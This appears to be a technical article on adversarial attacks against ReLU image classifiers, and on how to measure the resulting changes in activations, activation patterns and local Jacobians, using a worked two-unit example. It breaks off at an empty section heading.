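# How adversarial perturbations change the activations of ReLU networks, and whether the attack method and data augmentation matter

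## ReLU networks, adversarial attacks and data augmentation

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a neural network misclassifies it. In a typical demonstration, *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) shows a photograph of a whale beside a copy that looks the same to a person but that the classifier labels "turtle". Szegedy and colleagues first described the effect in 2013, and most defences against it have since failed.

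Robustness tests usually record how much the input changed and whether the predicted label changed. An attack also changes the network's activations, the intermediate values it computes between input and label. For networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), that change can be described quite exactly because these networks are piecewise linear.

### What a ReLU network computes

A network consists of layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total, $z$. The result is the unit's activation. For a ReLU, the function is $\max(0, z)$, which leaves a positive $z$ unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A unit is on if its activation is positive and off if it is zero. The last layer has no ReLU and outputs one score per class, called a logit. The predicted class is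 the one with the highest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities without changing their order.

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to work through by hand:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 0.4), \qquad f = h_1 - 3h_2.$$

Two classes need only one output, $f$, whose sign gives the class. The clean input, before any attack, is (1.0, 0.2). The sum at the first unit is 0.8, so $h_1 = 0.8$. The sum at the second is −0.2, so $h_2 = 0$. The activations are therefore (0.8, 0), and the output is $f = 0.8$, so the class is positive.

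The activation pattern records which units are on (1) and which are off (0), and here it is (1, 0). Every input with $x_1 > x_2$ and $x_2 \le 0.4$ has this pattern, and the network computes $f = x_1 - x_2$ for all of them. If $x_2$ rises above 0.4 while $x_1 > x_2$, the second unit turns on, the pattern becomes (1, 1), and the formula becomes $f = x_1 - 4x_2 + 1.2$. The lines $x_1 = x_2$ and $x_2 = 0.4$ divide the plane into four regions, each with its own linear formula. At a border between regions, the slope jumps but the output doesn't, because the unit that switches has activation zero there.

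The same thing happens at any size. When the pattern is fixed, each ReLU just multiplies its sum by one or by zero, and a chain of weighted sums and such multiplications is an affine map (a linear map plus a constant). Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks*, write this out. For one hidden layer with weights $W^{(1)}$ and biases $b^{(1)}$, an output layer $W^{(2)}, b^{(2)}$, and a diagonal matrix $D$ that holds the pattern, the network on that region is

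$$f(x) = W^{(2)} D\, W^{(1)} x + W^{(2)} D\, b^{(1)} + b^{(2)}.$$

They extend it to deeper networks one layer at a time, and prove that each region is a convex polyhedron, because every unit contributes one linear inequality. The matrix multiplying $x$ is the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, and it is constant within each region. In the small network, it is (1, −1) at the clean input and (1, −4) across the border.

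*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) identifies six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in the literature. One of its example networks, with six hidden units, has seven regions under one definition and three under some of the others. Under the definition that gives seven, a region is the set of inputs that share an activation pattern. This definition is the useful one for studying activations, because two inputs can get the same output formula from different sets of active units.

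The description of ReLU networks as affine within regions also covers practical image classifiers, with small additions. Convolutions are affine, and so is batch normalization (a rescaling of each layer's values) once training is over. Armenta (2026) shows in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* that max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, adds region borders wherever a different value becomes the largest. Smooth activation functions such as GELU don't fit this description, because they have no off state and create no such regions. ReLU remains in use in robustness research. Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025) tested ten alternatives in *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*, and none beat ReLU on both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack.

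### Norms and budgets

An adversarial perturbation is the adversarial input minus the clean input, and its size is measured with a norm. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) describe the three commonly used norms. The $L_0$ norm counts how many coordinates changed, the $L_2$ norm is the Euclidean length, and the $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. They add that none of these perfectly measures how similar two images look to a person.

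The budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest perturbation that an attack may use, measured in the chosen norm. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, use it to define adversarial inputs. Given an input that the classifier labels correctly, a second input is adversarial if the classifier labels it differently, it lies within $\varepsilon$ of the first, and it is still a valid image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1.

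*Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) uses typical limits on perturbation size, which are 8/255 in $L_\infty$ (eight brightness steps out of 255) and about 0.5 in $L_2$ for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and if all of them change by 8/255, the $L_2$ length of the perturbation is about 1.7, more than three times the $L_2$ limit. So comparing an $L_\infty$ attack with an $L_2$ attack usually also means comparing a larger perturbation with a smaller one.

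### Six attack algorithms

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It works on the loss, the number that training tries to make small, which for a classifier is usually the cross-entropy: minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct class. FGSM treats the loss $L$ as linear around the clean input. Under an $L_\infty$ budget the best move is then to shift every coordinate by the full $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss:

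$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L).$$

In the small network the correct class is positive, so the loss rises as $f$ falls. The Jacobian at the clean input is (1, −1), so the attack lowers $x_1$ and raises $x_2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$ the adversarial input is (0.7, 0.5). The activations are then $h_1 = 0.7 - 0.5 = 0.2$ and $h_2 = 0.5 - 0.4 = 0.1$, which give $f = 0.2 - 0.3 = -0.1$ and change the predicted class. The second unit becomes active two thirds of the way from the clean input to the adversarial input, where $x_2$ passes 0.4.

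Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the sign step with a smaller step size, recomputes the gradient each time, and moves the point back inside the budget whenever a step takes it outside. It often begins at a random point within the budget. On the small network, PGD ends at (0.7, 0.5), the same point as the single step, because the gradient has the same signs on both sides of the border. In a large network, the gradient changes direction along the way, and the repeated steps find higher losses. PGD was still the standard benchmark attack in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

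In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The final losses were nearly equal, but the end points lay about as far apart as random points within the perturbation budget. One clean input therefore has many adversarial inputs around it, and a single run of PGD finds one of them.

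Auto-PGD (APGD), by Croce and Hein, removes the need to choose a step size. The first step is twice the perturbation budget. At set checkpoints, the algorithm halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving, then resumes from the best point so far. When a network gives the correct class a probability close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy can round to zero, which leaves PGD without a direction to step in. Croce and Hein therefore propose a second loss, which divides the difference between the correct class's logit and the largest other logit by the difference between the largest and third-largest logits, so that rescaling the logits doesn't change the loss. With plain cross-entropy, APGD beat the best of six PGD variants on 32 of 43 networks trained for robustness.

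Carlini and Wagner turn the problem round. Their $L_2$ attack has no budget and looks for a small perturbation $\delta$ that changes the class to a target $t$:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} z_i - z_t,\ -\kappa\Big),$$

where the $z_i$ are the logits at $x + \delta$. The second term is a margin: it is positive as long as some other class is ahead of the target. A binary search looks for the smallest weight $c$ that still yields a misclassification. The constant $\kappa$ sets how far ahead the target has to be. Carlini and Wagner use $\kappa = 0$, so once the target draws level there is nothing to gain from going further, and the first term pulls the point back towards the clean input.

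DeepFool also aims for the smallest perturbation. If a two-class classifier $f$ were affine, its decision boundary would be flat, and the shortest path to it would be the perpendicular step $-f(x)\,\nabla f / \lVert\nabla f\rVert_2^2$. DeepFool takes that step, linearises $f$ again at the new point, and repeats until the class changes. It lengthens the final perturbation by 2 per cent to carry the point over the boundary. With more than two classes, it steps towards the nearest of the linearised boundaries. On GoogLeNet, a network for classifying photographs, the average perturbation had 0.19 per cent of the image's norm. For FGSM, the figure was 4.7 per cent, with $\varepsilon$ just large enough to fool the network on 90 per cent of the images.

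Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that DeepFool is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. In the small network, its first step travels about 0.57 to (0.6, 0.6), where $f$ is already −0.6, so it stops. The nearest boundary point is only 0.34 from the starting point. The step was too long because DeepFool calculated its length from the gradient in the region where $h_2$ is off, but $h_2$ turned on halfway through the step.

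*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) introduces an attack that uses only the classifier's scores, not its gradients. The $L_\infty$ version first adds vertical stripes to the image, each $\varepsilon$ brighter or darker in every colour channel. It then tries random square patches of the same strength, keeping a patch only if it reduces the correct class's score relative to the highest score among the other classes. The patches shrink over time, and the search ends at the first misclassification.

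### Spending the budget or stopping at the boundary

*AttackBench* (2024) sorts attacks by the problem they solve. FGSM, PGD and APGD are fixed-budget attacks, which try to maximise the loss within $\varepsilon$. Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool are minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that causes misclassification. In the small network, moving both coordinates by equal amounts reaches the boundary when each has moved by 0.28. A minimum-norm attack in $L_\infty$ would stop just beyond that. FGSM uses its full budget, reaching $f = -0.1$ with $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and $f = -0.6$ with $\varepsilon = 0.4$.

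Square fits neither description well. Its perturbation uses nearly the whole budget from the first stripe onwards, yet it stops as soon as the class flips. An attack can therefore make a large perturbation without moving the input far past the decision boundary. Armenta ran all six attacks on six networks trained on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) and compared how far each one moved the logits. DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and Square barely moved them, PGD and APGD pushed them far past the boundary, and FGSM fell in between. This complicates any claim that one algorithm disturbs a network's activations differently from another, since the difference may come only from how far past the boundary each attack stopped.

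### Ordinary augmentation and adversarial training

Most image classifiers train on altered copies of their training images as well as on the originals. Cropping or mirroring a picture of a cat, or adding random noise to it, doesn't change its label. Mixup blends two images and their labels in the same proportion, such as 70 per cent cat and 30 per cent dog. These methods all count as ordinary augmentation because the copies can be made without using the network.

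Adversarial training does consult it. At each stage an attack perturbs the training inputs against the network as it currently stands, and the network then trains on the results with the original labels. Mądry and colleagues write this as a problem with two layers,

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

in which the attack does the inner maximisation and training adjusts the weights $\theta$. Goodfellow and colleagues put the contrast in terms of the data. Ordinary augmentation uses changes that one expects to meet in the test set, whereas adversarial training uses inputs that are unlikely to occur naturally.

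Random noise within the budget is a poor substitute for adversarial examples in training, even though the adversarial input is one of the points that noise could produce. If noise shifts each coordinate of the clean input (1.0, 0.2) by 0.3 up or down at random, only one of the four possible results, (0.7, 0.5), changes the class. With thousands of coordinates, the signs of the noise almost never line up with the gradient, and on average their effects cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST with a maxout network, which is piecewise linear like a ReLU network. Its error rate on FGSM inputs was 89.4 per cent after normal training and 17.9 per cent after adversarial training. Training with two kinds of noise of the same maximum size left the error rate at 86.2 and 90.4 per cent.

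People often combine adversarial training with data augmentation. Dang and colleagues, for example, train on PGD inputs together with noisy copies and softened labels, so it is hard to attribute a change inside their network to any one of these.

### The displacement

The displacement at a layer is its adversarial activations minus its clean ones. In the small network, this is (0.2, 0.1) minus (0.8, 0), or (−0.6, 0.1). The fall in $h_1$ lowers the output by 0.6, and the rise in $h_2$ lowers it by another 0.3. $h_2$ changed far less than $h_1$, but without its change the output would have been 0.2 and the class would have stayed the same.

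In a network with thousands or millions of units, the displacement could consist mostly of shifts in units that were already on, or units that switch on or off could account for much of the effect. The displacement may be spread over many directions or confined to a few, and it may grow or shrink from layer to layer. It may also depend on the attack, or on whether the network was trained with crops, mixup or adversarial examples. Most of the relevant measurements come from image classifiers, many of them small.

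The answers matter for an older dispute about why networks are vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this vulnerability to networks being too linear. Others argue that adversarial inputs leave the part of the input space where natural data lie, or attribute the vulnerability to the features that networks learn and how these overlap. Each explanation implies something about the displacement, but it remains unclear which one the measured displacements support.

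## Measuring the change in activation values

In symbols, with $h_\ell(x)$ for the activations at layer $\ell$ on a clean input $x$, and $x'$ for the adversarial input, the displacement is

$$\Delta_\ell = h_\ell(x') - h_\ell(x).$$

The change in a layer's activations has one entry per unit, so a layer of 512 units gives 512 numbers for every attacked image. Researchers reduce these to one number per image or one number for a whole set of images. Two reasonable summaries can rank the same two attacks in opposite orders.

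### Length, direction and growth

The simplest summary of the displacement is its Euclidean length. In the small network the displacement is (−0.6, 0.1), so its length is $\sqrt{0.36 + 0.01} \approx 0.61$. The length doesn't capture direction. Reversing both of FGSM's changes to the input moves the activations from (0.8, 0) to (1.4, 0), a displacement of length 0.60, which is almost as long as the adversarial one. But the output rises from 0.8 to 1.4, and the input ends up further from the decision boundary.

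Cosine distance compares the directions of the clean and adversarial activation vectors:

$$1 - \frac{h_\ell(x)\cdot h_\ell(x')}{\lVert h_\ell(x)\rVert\,\lVert h_\ell(x')\rVert}.$$

The cosine distance between (0.8, 0) and (0.2, 0.1) is about 0.11. If the first unit had fallen to 0.2 and the second had stayed off, the cosine distance would have been zero, although the displacement would still have had length 0.6. Missing this kind of shrinkage is often harmless at the last hidden layer. If the output layer has no biases, shrinking all the activations by the same factor shrinks every logit by that factor and can't change the predicted class. At earlier layers, a uniform shrinkage can change the class even though the cosine distance at that layer is zero, because the biases in later layers don't shrink with the activations.

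Lengths from different layers aren't directly comparable. Steinberg and Munro (2022), in *Deviations in Representations Induced by Adversarial Attacks*, followed CIFAR-10 images through a ResNet-18, a convolutional network with shortcut connections, which has 65,536 activations at one early checkpoint and 512 near the end. They divided each distance by the mean distance between two clean images at the same layer, which they computed over all 42.9 million pairs from 9,267 images. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, use the median instead:

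$$d_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert h_\ell(x_i') - h_\ell(x_i)\rVert_2}{\mathrm{median}_{i\neq j}\,\lVert h_\ell(x_i) - h_\ell(x_j)\rVert_2}.$$

A value of 1 would mean that the attack moves an image's activations about as far as the typical distance between the activations of two unrelated clean images. Ismalej and colleagues trained 48 small networks on MNIST. In the networks they both trained and attacked with FGSM at 16/255, the mean displacement in the last hidden layer was 3.36 and the median clean distance was 23.1, a ratio of 0.145.

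Whether 0.145 is large depends on how the clean activations are arranged. With ten equally common classes, about nine in ten pairs contain images from different classes, so the denominator mostly reflects the distance between classes. A displacement of 0.145 could be tiny compared with the spread of a single class, or several times that spread. Training can also change the ratio by changing only the denominator. At the same nominal budget, the networks trained against a different attack had a median clean distance of 29.7, so the same raw displacement would give a smaller normalised one. Ismalej and colleagues publish the numerator and denominator separately, which helps.

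Growth from one layer to the next is the ratio $\lVert\Delta_{\ell+1}\rVert / \lVert\Delta_\ell\rVert$. In the small network, the displacement has length 0.42 at the input, 0.61 at the hidden layer and 0.9 at the output, so the growth factors are 1.43 and 1.48. For larger networks, it is better to compare normalised displacements. Even these can increase with depth either because the adversarial activations move further from the clean ones or because the clean activations move closer to each other.

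Averages also depend on which images are included. Steinberg and Munro kept only successful attacks, which left 7,710 images for FGSM and 9,267 for Carlini–Wagner, so their averages cover a somewhat different set of images for each attack. Ismalej and colleagues used the same 1,000 test images for every attack, whether or not the attack changed the label, so their averages mix successes with failures.

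### The rescaling objection

Multiply the first hidden unit of the small network by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(10x_1 - 10x_2), \qquad f = 0.1\,h_1 - 3h_2.$$

Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(10z) = 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, the output is unchanged for every input, so the decision boundary is the same and FGSM finds the same adversarial input. But the activations now go from (8, 0) to (2, 0.1), a displacement of (−6, 0.1), whose length is about 6.0 instead of 0.61.

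Armenta proves in general that multiplying all the weights and biases of a hidden layer by any $\lambda > 0$ and dividing the next layer's weights by $\lambda$ leaves the network's function unchanged but multiplies every distance between activations at that layer by $\lambda$. The choice of $\lambda$ can therefore give a nonzero displacement any positive length. The same rescaling works in networks with batch normalization if the factor is applied to the normalization's scale and shift. Growth factors are just as arbitrary. If both hidden units in the small network are multiplied by 10, the growth factors change from 1.43 and 1.48 to 14.3 and 0.148, and only their product stays the same.

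Scaling all of a layer's activations by a single factor changes neither $d_{\text{norm}}$ nor the cosine distance, because the factor cancels between the numerator and the denominator in both.

Scaling different units by different factors is harder to handle. Armenta shows that this also leaves a ReLU network's function unchanged, as long as each factor is positive and the outgoing weights compensate, but it can change both $d_{\text{norm}}$ and cosine distance. In the small network, multiplying only the first unit by 10 lowers the cosine distance from 0.11 to 0.001, while multiplying only the second by 10 raises it to 0.80. In $d_{\text{norm}}$, a unit with a large factor dominates both the displacement and the clean distances, so the ratio mostly measures that unit.

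Even on one fixed network, the scale factors can change which of two attacks appears to disturb the activations more. The FGSM input from before displaces the activations by (−0.6, 0.1), which has length 0.61. The nearest point on the decision boundary, where an ideal minimum-norm $L_2$ attack would end, displaces them by (−0.41, 0.13), which has length 0.43, so FGSM disturbs them more. If the second unit is multiplied by 10 and its outgoing weight is divided by 10, the lengths become 1.17 and 1.36, and the order is reversed. Comparisons between networks that differ in their training data or augmentation are even less reliable, because each training run produces its own scales.

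One repair is to measure each unit in its own standard deviations. Gigante, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks*, do this for a similar reason: a larger weight in the next layer can magnify any difference in activation, so its absolute size means little. They subtract each unit's mean over a sample of inputs and divide by its standard deviation $\sigma_j$. In a displacement the means cancel if the same clean statistics apply to both inputs, which leaves

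$$\tilde\Delta_j = \frac{\Delta_j}{\sigma_j}.$$

Multiplying unit $j$ by 10 also multiplies $\sigma_j$ by 10 and leaves $\tilde\Delta_j$ unchanged. The drawback is that $\tilde\Delta_j$ gives a lot of weight to units that are rarely on. Suppose a unit has activation $a$ on one clean image in a thousand and zero on the rest. Its standard deviation is about $0.032a$, so an attack that raises its activation from zero to $a$ moves it by 32 standard deviations. For a unit that has activation $a$ on half of the images and zero on the rest, the same change is only two standard deviations. A unit that is off for every clean image has a standard deviation of zero, so its change can't be measured this way, even though an attack may well turn it on.

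Another option is to multiply each unit's change by its outgoing weight. In the small network, this gives the two contributions to the fall in the output, −0.6 and −0.3, and rescaling the hidden units doesn't change them. This works cleanly only at the last hidden layer, because the outgoing weights of earlier layers lead to other hidden units, whose scales are also arbitrary.

Standard measures of similarity between two sets of activations have the same weakness. Armenta multiplied each last-layer feature of three ImageNet networks by its own random factor between 0 and 2, and repeated this 50 times per network on 25,000 images. The rescaled networks computed the same functions as the originals. Yet centred kernel alignment (CKA), a widely used similarity score that equals 1 for identical representations, averaged between 0.90 and 0.94, and none of the other measures that returned a value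 gave a perfect match. Canonical correlation analysis would have cancelled the factors, because it is unaffected by any invertible linear map. The counterpart for displacements is the Mahalanobis length $\sqrt{\Delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \Delta}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the clean activations. It also cancels these factors, but it needs a reliable estimate of the whole covariance matrix, and it magnifies movement in directions where clean activations hardly vary.

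### Comparing populations

A displacement belongs to one image and its attacked copy. One can also ask whether the adversarial activations, taken together, have a different distribution from the clean ones. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures this. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define it as the largest difference in average value, between the two populations, that any function from a chosen class can produce. If the class comes from a kernel $k$, a function that scores how similar two points are, the squared MMD can be estimated from $n$ clean activations $u_i$ and $n$ adversarial activations $v_i$ as

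$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(u_i,u_j) + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(v_i,v_j) - \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(u_i,v_j).$$

The first two terms are the average similarity within each population, and the last is twice the average similarity between the two populations. If the populations are far apart, the last term is small and the MMD is large.

The usual kernel is Gaussian, $k(u,v) = \exp(-\gamma\lVert u-v\rVert^2)$. With it, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. This isn't true of all kernels. Gretton and colleagues point out that a polynomial kernel of degree two can't distinguish distributions with the same mean and variance but different kurtosis, which reflects how heavy the tails are. The constant $\gamma$ sets the distance at which two points stop counting as similar. Ismalej and colleagues set it to one over the squared median distance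 in the pooled sample, so multiplying all of a layer's activations by the same factor doesn't change the MMD, but multiplying different units by different factors can.

A squared MMD of 0.003 has no obvious meaning, and *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) cautions that values from different kernels aren't comparable. Researchers therefore often use a permutation test. They pool the clean and adversarial activations, then shuffle the labels and recompute the MMD, typically 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with an MMD at least as large as the real one. If no shuffle reaches it, Ismalej and colleagues report 0.000 and interpret it as "below 0.001". *Modelling phylogeny in 16S rRNA gene sequencing datasets using string-based kernels* (2022) instead adds one to both the number of shuffles that reach the real MMD and the total number of shuffles, so the p-value is never zero.

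MMD compares the activations of clean and attacked images as two populations, without matching each image to its attacked copy. Suppose an attack paired each cat image with a dog image and swapped their activations. Every image would be misclassified and every displacement would be large, but the two populations would be identical, so the MMD would be zero. Real attacks won't produce an exact swap, but an attack that moves images from each class into the others can change the overall distribution much less than the individual displacements would suggest.

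The pairing also distorts the p-value. The theory of Gretton and colleagues assumes that the two samples are independent, but here each adversarial activation has its clean original in the other sample. This makes the samples more alike than two independent sets of images would be. Repeated comparisons of independent sets of clean images would give p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. In one of the MNIST comparisons with the weakest FGSM attack, the average p-value was 1.000. An average that high results from the pairing, and it means that the test is less able to detect a small but real shift. A better test for paired data would shuffle labels only within pairs, swapping the labels of each image's two activations with probability one half.

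Dependence among the adversarial inputs can cause the opposite error. In *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020) attacked each CIFAR-10 image four times with Square, or attacked the images on which the classifier had trained. In both cases, a permutation test at the 5 per cent level raised false alarms more than 5 per cent of the time. When they replaced the test's shuffling with a wild bootstrap, which resamples using random weights that are correlated from one observation to the next, false alarms fell back to a normal rate.

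Gao and colleagues also explain why the Gaussian-kernel test had often failed to distinguish adversarial images from clean ones, a failure they reproduced with six attacks. The bandwidth was untuned, and a Gaussian kernel on pixels measures similarity between images poorly. A tuned kernel built on features from a trained classifier did detect the difference. So a high p-value may mean either that the kernel is weak or that the activations are undisturbed. A low p-value can also mislead, because with enough images even a trivial shift becomes statistically significant.

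Neighbour recovery brings the pairing back. For each adversarial activation, find the $k$ nearest clean activations and check whether its own clean original is among them:

$$R_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[\,i \in \mathcal{N}_k(h_\ell(x_i'))\,\big],$$

where $\mathcal{N}_k$ is the set of indices of those $k$ neighbours. Ismalej and colleagues use $k = 10$ with 1,000 clean images, so an adversarial activation with no relation to its original would recover it about 1 per cent of the time. Only the order of the distances matters, so a common factor again has no effect. Separate factors can still change which neighbours are nearest.

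Recovery stays at 1 until an activation has moved past about nine of its neighbours, and the distance this takes depends on how dense the region is. In a dense cluster of images of the digit 7, a small move can push the original out of the top ten without taking the image near another digit. In a sparse region, the original may stay in the top ten even after a long move. Adding more clean images makes every region denser and lowers recovery, even if the network and the attack stay the same.

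These measures disagreed sharply for the networks trained and attacked with FGSM at 16/255. Normalised displacement was 0.145 and the permutation test gave an average p-value of 0.009, which points to a shift in the population. Yet recovery was 0.993, meaning that almost every image was still close to its clean original, even though accuracy fell from 0.907 to 0.721. An image near the decision boundary can change class without leaving its neighbourhood, so high recovery is poor evidence that an attack has failed.

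### Measuring in an M-PHATE embedding

The figures so far come from the raw activations of the 64 units in the last hidden layer. The main results of Ismalej and colleagues instead use three coordinates produced by M-PHATE, which Gigante and colleagues designed to visualise how a network's hidden units develop during training. Ismalej and colleagues treat each image as a point, with one slice of the data for the clean activations and one for the adversarial activations.

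Within each slice, M-PHATE turns distances into affinities, using a bandwidth for each point that depends on how close its neighbours are. It also links each clean point to its adversarial copy. From these affinities it builds a random walk over all the points. If $P^t(i)$ lists the probabilities of where a walk from point $i$ will be after $t$ steps, the distance between two points is

$$\lVert \log P^t(i) - \log P^t(j)\rVert_2 .$$

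A final step, multidimensional scaling, places the points in two or three dimensions so as to match these distances as well as it can.

A distance based on random walks is a reasonable choice because a straight line between two activations may cross a region that no image's activations occupy. The random-walk distance reflects such gaps, unlike Euclidean distance. However, it also makes the distance between two points depend on every other point in the sample. Removing some images, or attacking them differently, can therefore change the measured displacement of an image whose own activations haven't changed.

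The links between copies create a subtler problem because their weights depend only on relative distances. A pair at distance $d_i$ gets a link of weight $\exp(-(d_i/\sigma)^2)$, where $\sigma$ is the mean distance over all pairs, so a pair at the average distance gets weight $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$ however strong the attack is. If an attack shifted every activation vector by the same amount in the same direction, the distances within each slice would stay the same and every link would have weight 0.37, so the graph would be identical for small and large shifts. Real displacements vary from image to image, so embedded displacements do respond to the attack, but they are a poor measure of its absolute size.

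Three dimensions also can't preserve all the neighbourhoods of a 64-dimensional space. When Gigante and colleagues embedded the hidden units of an MNIST network, only 26 per cent of each unit's ten nearest neighbours within a slice survived, though this was more than with any of the three other methods they tried. Neighbour recovery in the embedding therefore reflects both the attack and the distortion from the embedding. Two of the MNIST comparisons show the difference: an undefended network under FGSM at 4/255, and a network trained and attacked with a single gradient step, scaled so that its largest coordinate is 16/255.

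| Network | Space | Normalised displacement | Recovery | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Raw activations | 0.073 | 1.000 | 0.918 |
| Undefended | M-PHATE | 0.097 | 0.783 | 0.123 |
| Adversarially trained | Raw activations | 0.072 | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Adversarially trained | M-PHATE | 0.089 | 0.837 | 0.218 |

Every adversarial point has its clean original among its ten nearest neighbours in the raw activations, but about a fifth of the points no longer do in the embedding. The p-values from the embedding also vary a lot between training runs. For the undefended network under the weakest FGSM attack, the mean over three runs was 0.43, with a standard deviation of 0.41.

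## Measuring the change in activation patterns and in the local linear map

Multiplying a hidden unit's activation by 10 doesn't turn the unit on or off, so the rescaling objection to most distances between activations doesn't apply to activation patterns. It doesn't apply to the Jacobian either, because the Jacobian depends only on the function that the network computes. An attack can change both. In the small network, FGSM moves the input from (1.0, 0.2) to (0.7, 0.5), which turns on one of the two hidden units and changes the Jacobian from (1, −1) to (1, −4).

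### Pattern distance

The pattern distance between two inputs is the number of ReLU units that are on for one of them and off for the other. If $D^{(\ell)}(x)$ is the diagonal matrix that holds the pattern of layer $\ell$ for input $x$, then

$$H(x,x') = \sum_\ell \sum_j \big|D^{(\ell)}_{jj}(x) - D^{(\ell)}_{jj}(x')\big|.$$

This is the Hamming distance between the two patterns. The small network's pattern goes from (1, 0) to (1, 1), so $H = 1$. Computing $H$ takes one forward pass per input. For networks with max-pooling, Armenta adds one to $H$ for each pooling window whose maximum is at a different position.

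A pattern distance summed over the whole network depends heavily on which layers have the most units. Jamil, King and colleagues (2022), in *Dual Graphs of Polyhedral Decompositions for the Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, recorded the patterns of 17 ReLU layers in ResNet-50, a classifier for ImageNet photographs. The first four of these layers have 802,816 units each and the last three have 100,352 each. About half of the 6.3 million units are in the first four layers, so the summed distance would mostly describe early layers. The fraction of units that switch in each layer is easier to interpret, though some units never switch. In the third layer, more than 15 per cent of the units were on for all 50,000 clean images and all their FGSM versions.

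Pattern distance also gives every switch the same weight. With a budget of 0.21, FGSM raises $h_2$ in the small network to only 0.01, which lowers the output by 0.03. With a budget of 0.35, $h_2$ reaches 0.15 and lowers the output by 0.45. The pattern distance is 1 in both cases. The fall in $h_1$ accounts for two thirds of the output change at a budget of 0.3, but it doesn't affect the pattern distance because $h_1$ stays on.

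*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) instead measures how close each unit is to switching. For a first-layer unit with weights $w$ and sum $z$, the input's distance to the border where the unit switches is $|z|/\lVert w\rVert_2$. In the small network, these distances are 0.57 and 0.20 at the clean input and 0.14 and 0.10 at the adversarial one, so the attack has moved the input closer to both borders. For a deeper unit, the distance is measured in the space of the previous layer's activations, so in a network without shortcut connections it again depends on their arbitrary scales.

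### How one switch changes the Jacobian

Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, work out what a single switch does to the local linear map. Leaving out the biases, they write the Jacobian $J$ on one region as a product of weight matrices, with a pattern matrix $D^{(\ell)}$ after each hidden layer's weights. To isolate layer $\ell$, they group everything that comes later in the network than its pattern matrix into $C$ and everything earlier into $B$, so that $J = C D^{(\ell)} B$. Suppose the input crosses a border where unit $i$ of this layer turns off and all the other units keep their states. Then one diagonal entry of $D^{(\ell)}$ drops from 1 to 0, and the product loses whatever passed through that unit:

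$$J_{\text{new}} = J - u\,v^\top,$$

where $u$ is column $i$ of $C$ and $v^\top$ is row $i$ of $B$. If the unit turns on instead, the minus sign becomes a plus.

The last term is a column multiplied by a row, so its rank is one. The column contains the effect of the unit's activation on each logit, and the row contains the effect of each input coordinate on the unit's sum. In the small network, $h_2$ has outgoing weight −3 and input weights (0, 1), so turning it on adds −3 × (0, 1) = (0, −3) to the Jacobian, which changes it from (1, −1) to (1, −4).

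With a single output, any change to the Jacobian has rank one, so the rank-one result is informative only when there are several classes. On CIFAR-10, the Jacobian has ten rows and 3,072 columns. One switch changes all ten rows by multiples of the same vector in input space. After $N$ switches, the change is a sum of $N$ rank-one terms, but its rank can't exceed ten. Rank therefore stops being informative quite early on a path with thousands of crossings. Johnson and Rim then use a related low-rank expansion to find input directions that adversarial perturbations tend to take.

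With biases included, the constant term of the affine map changes too. Turning on $h_2$ adds −3 × (−0.4) = 1.2 to it. The output therefore changes by $-3x_2 + 1.2$, which is zero at the border $x_2 = 0.4$.

### The knowledge matrix

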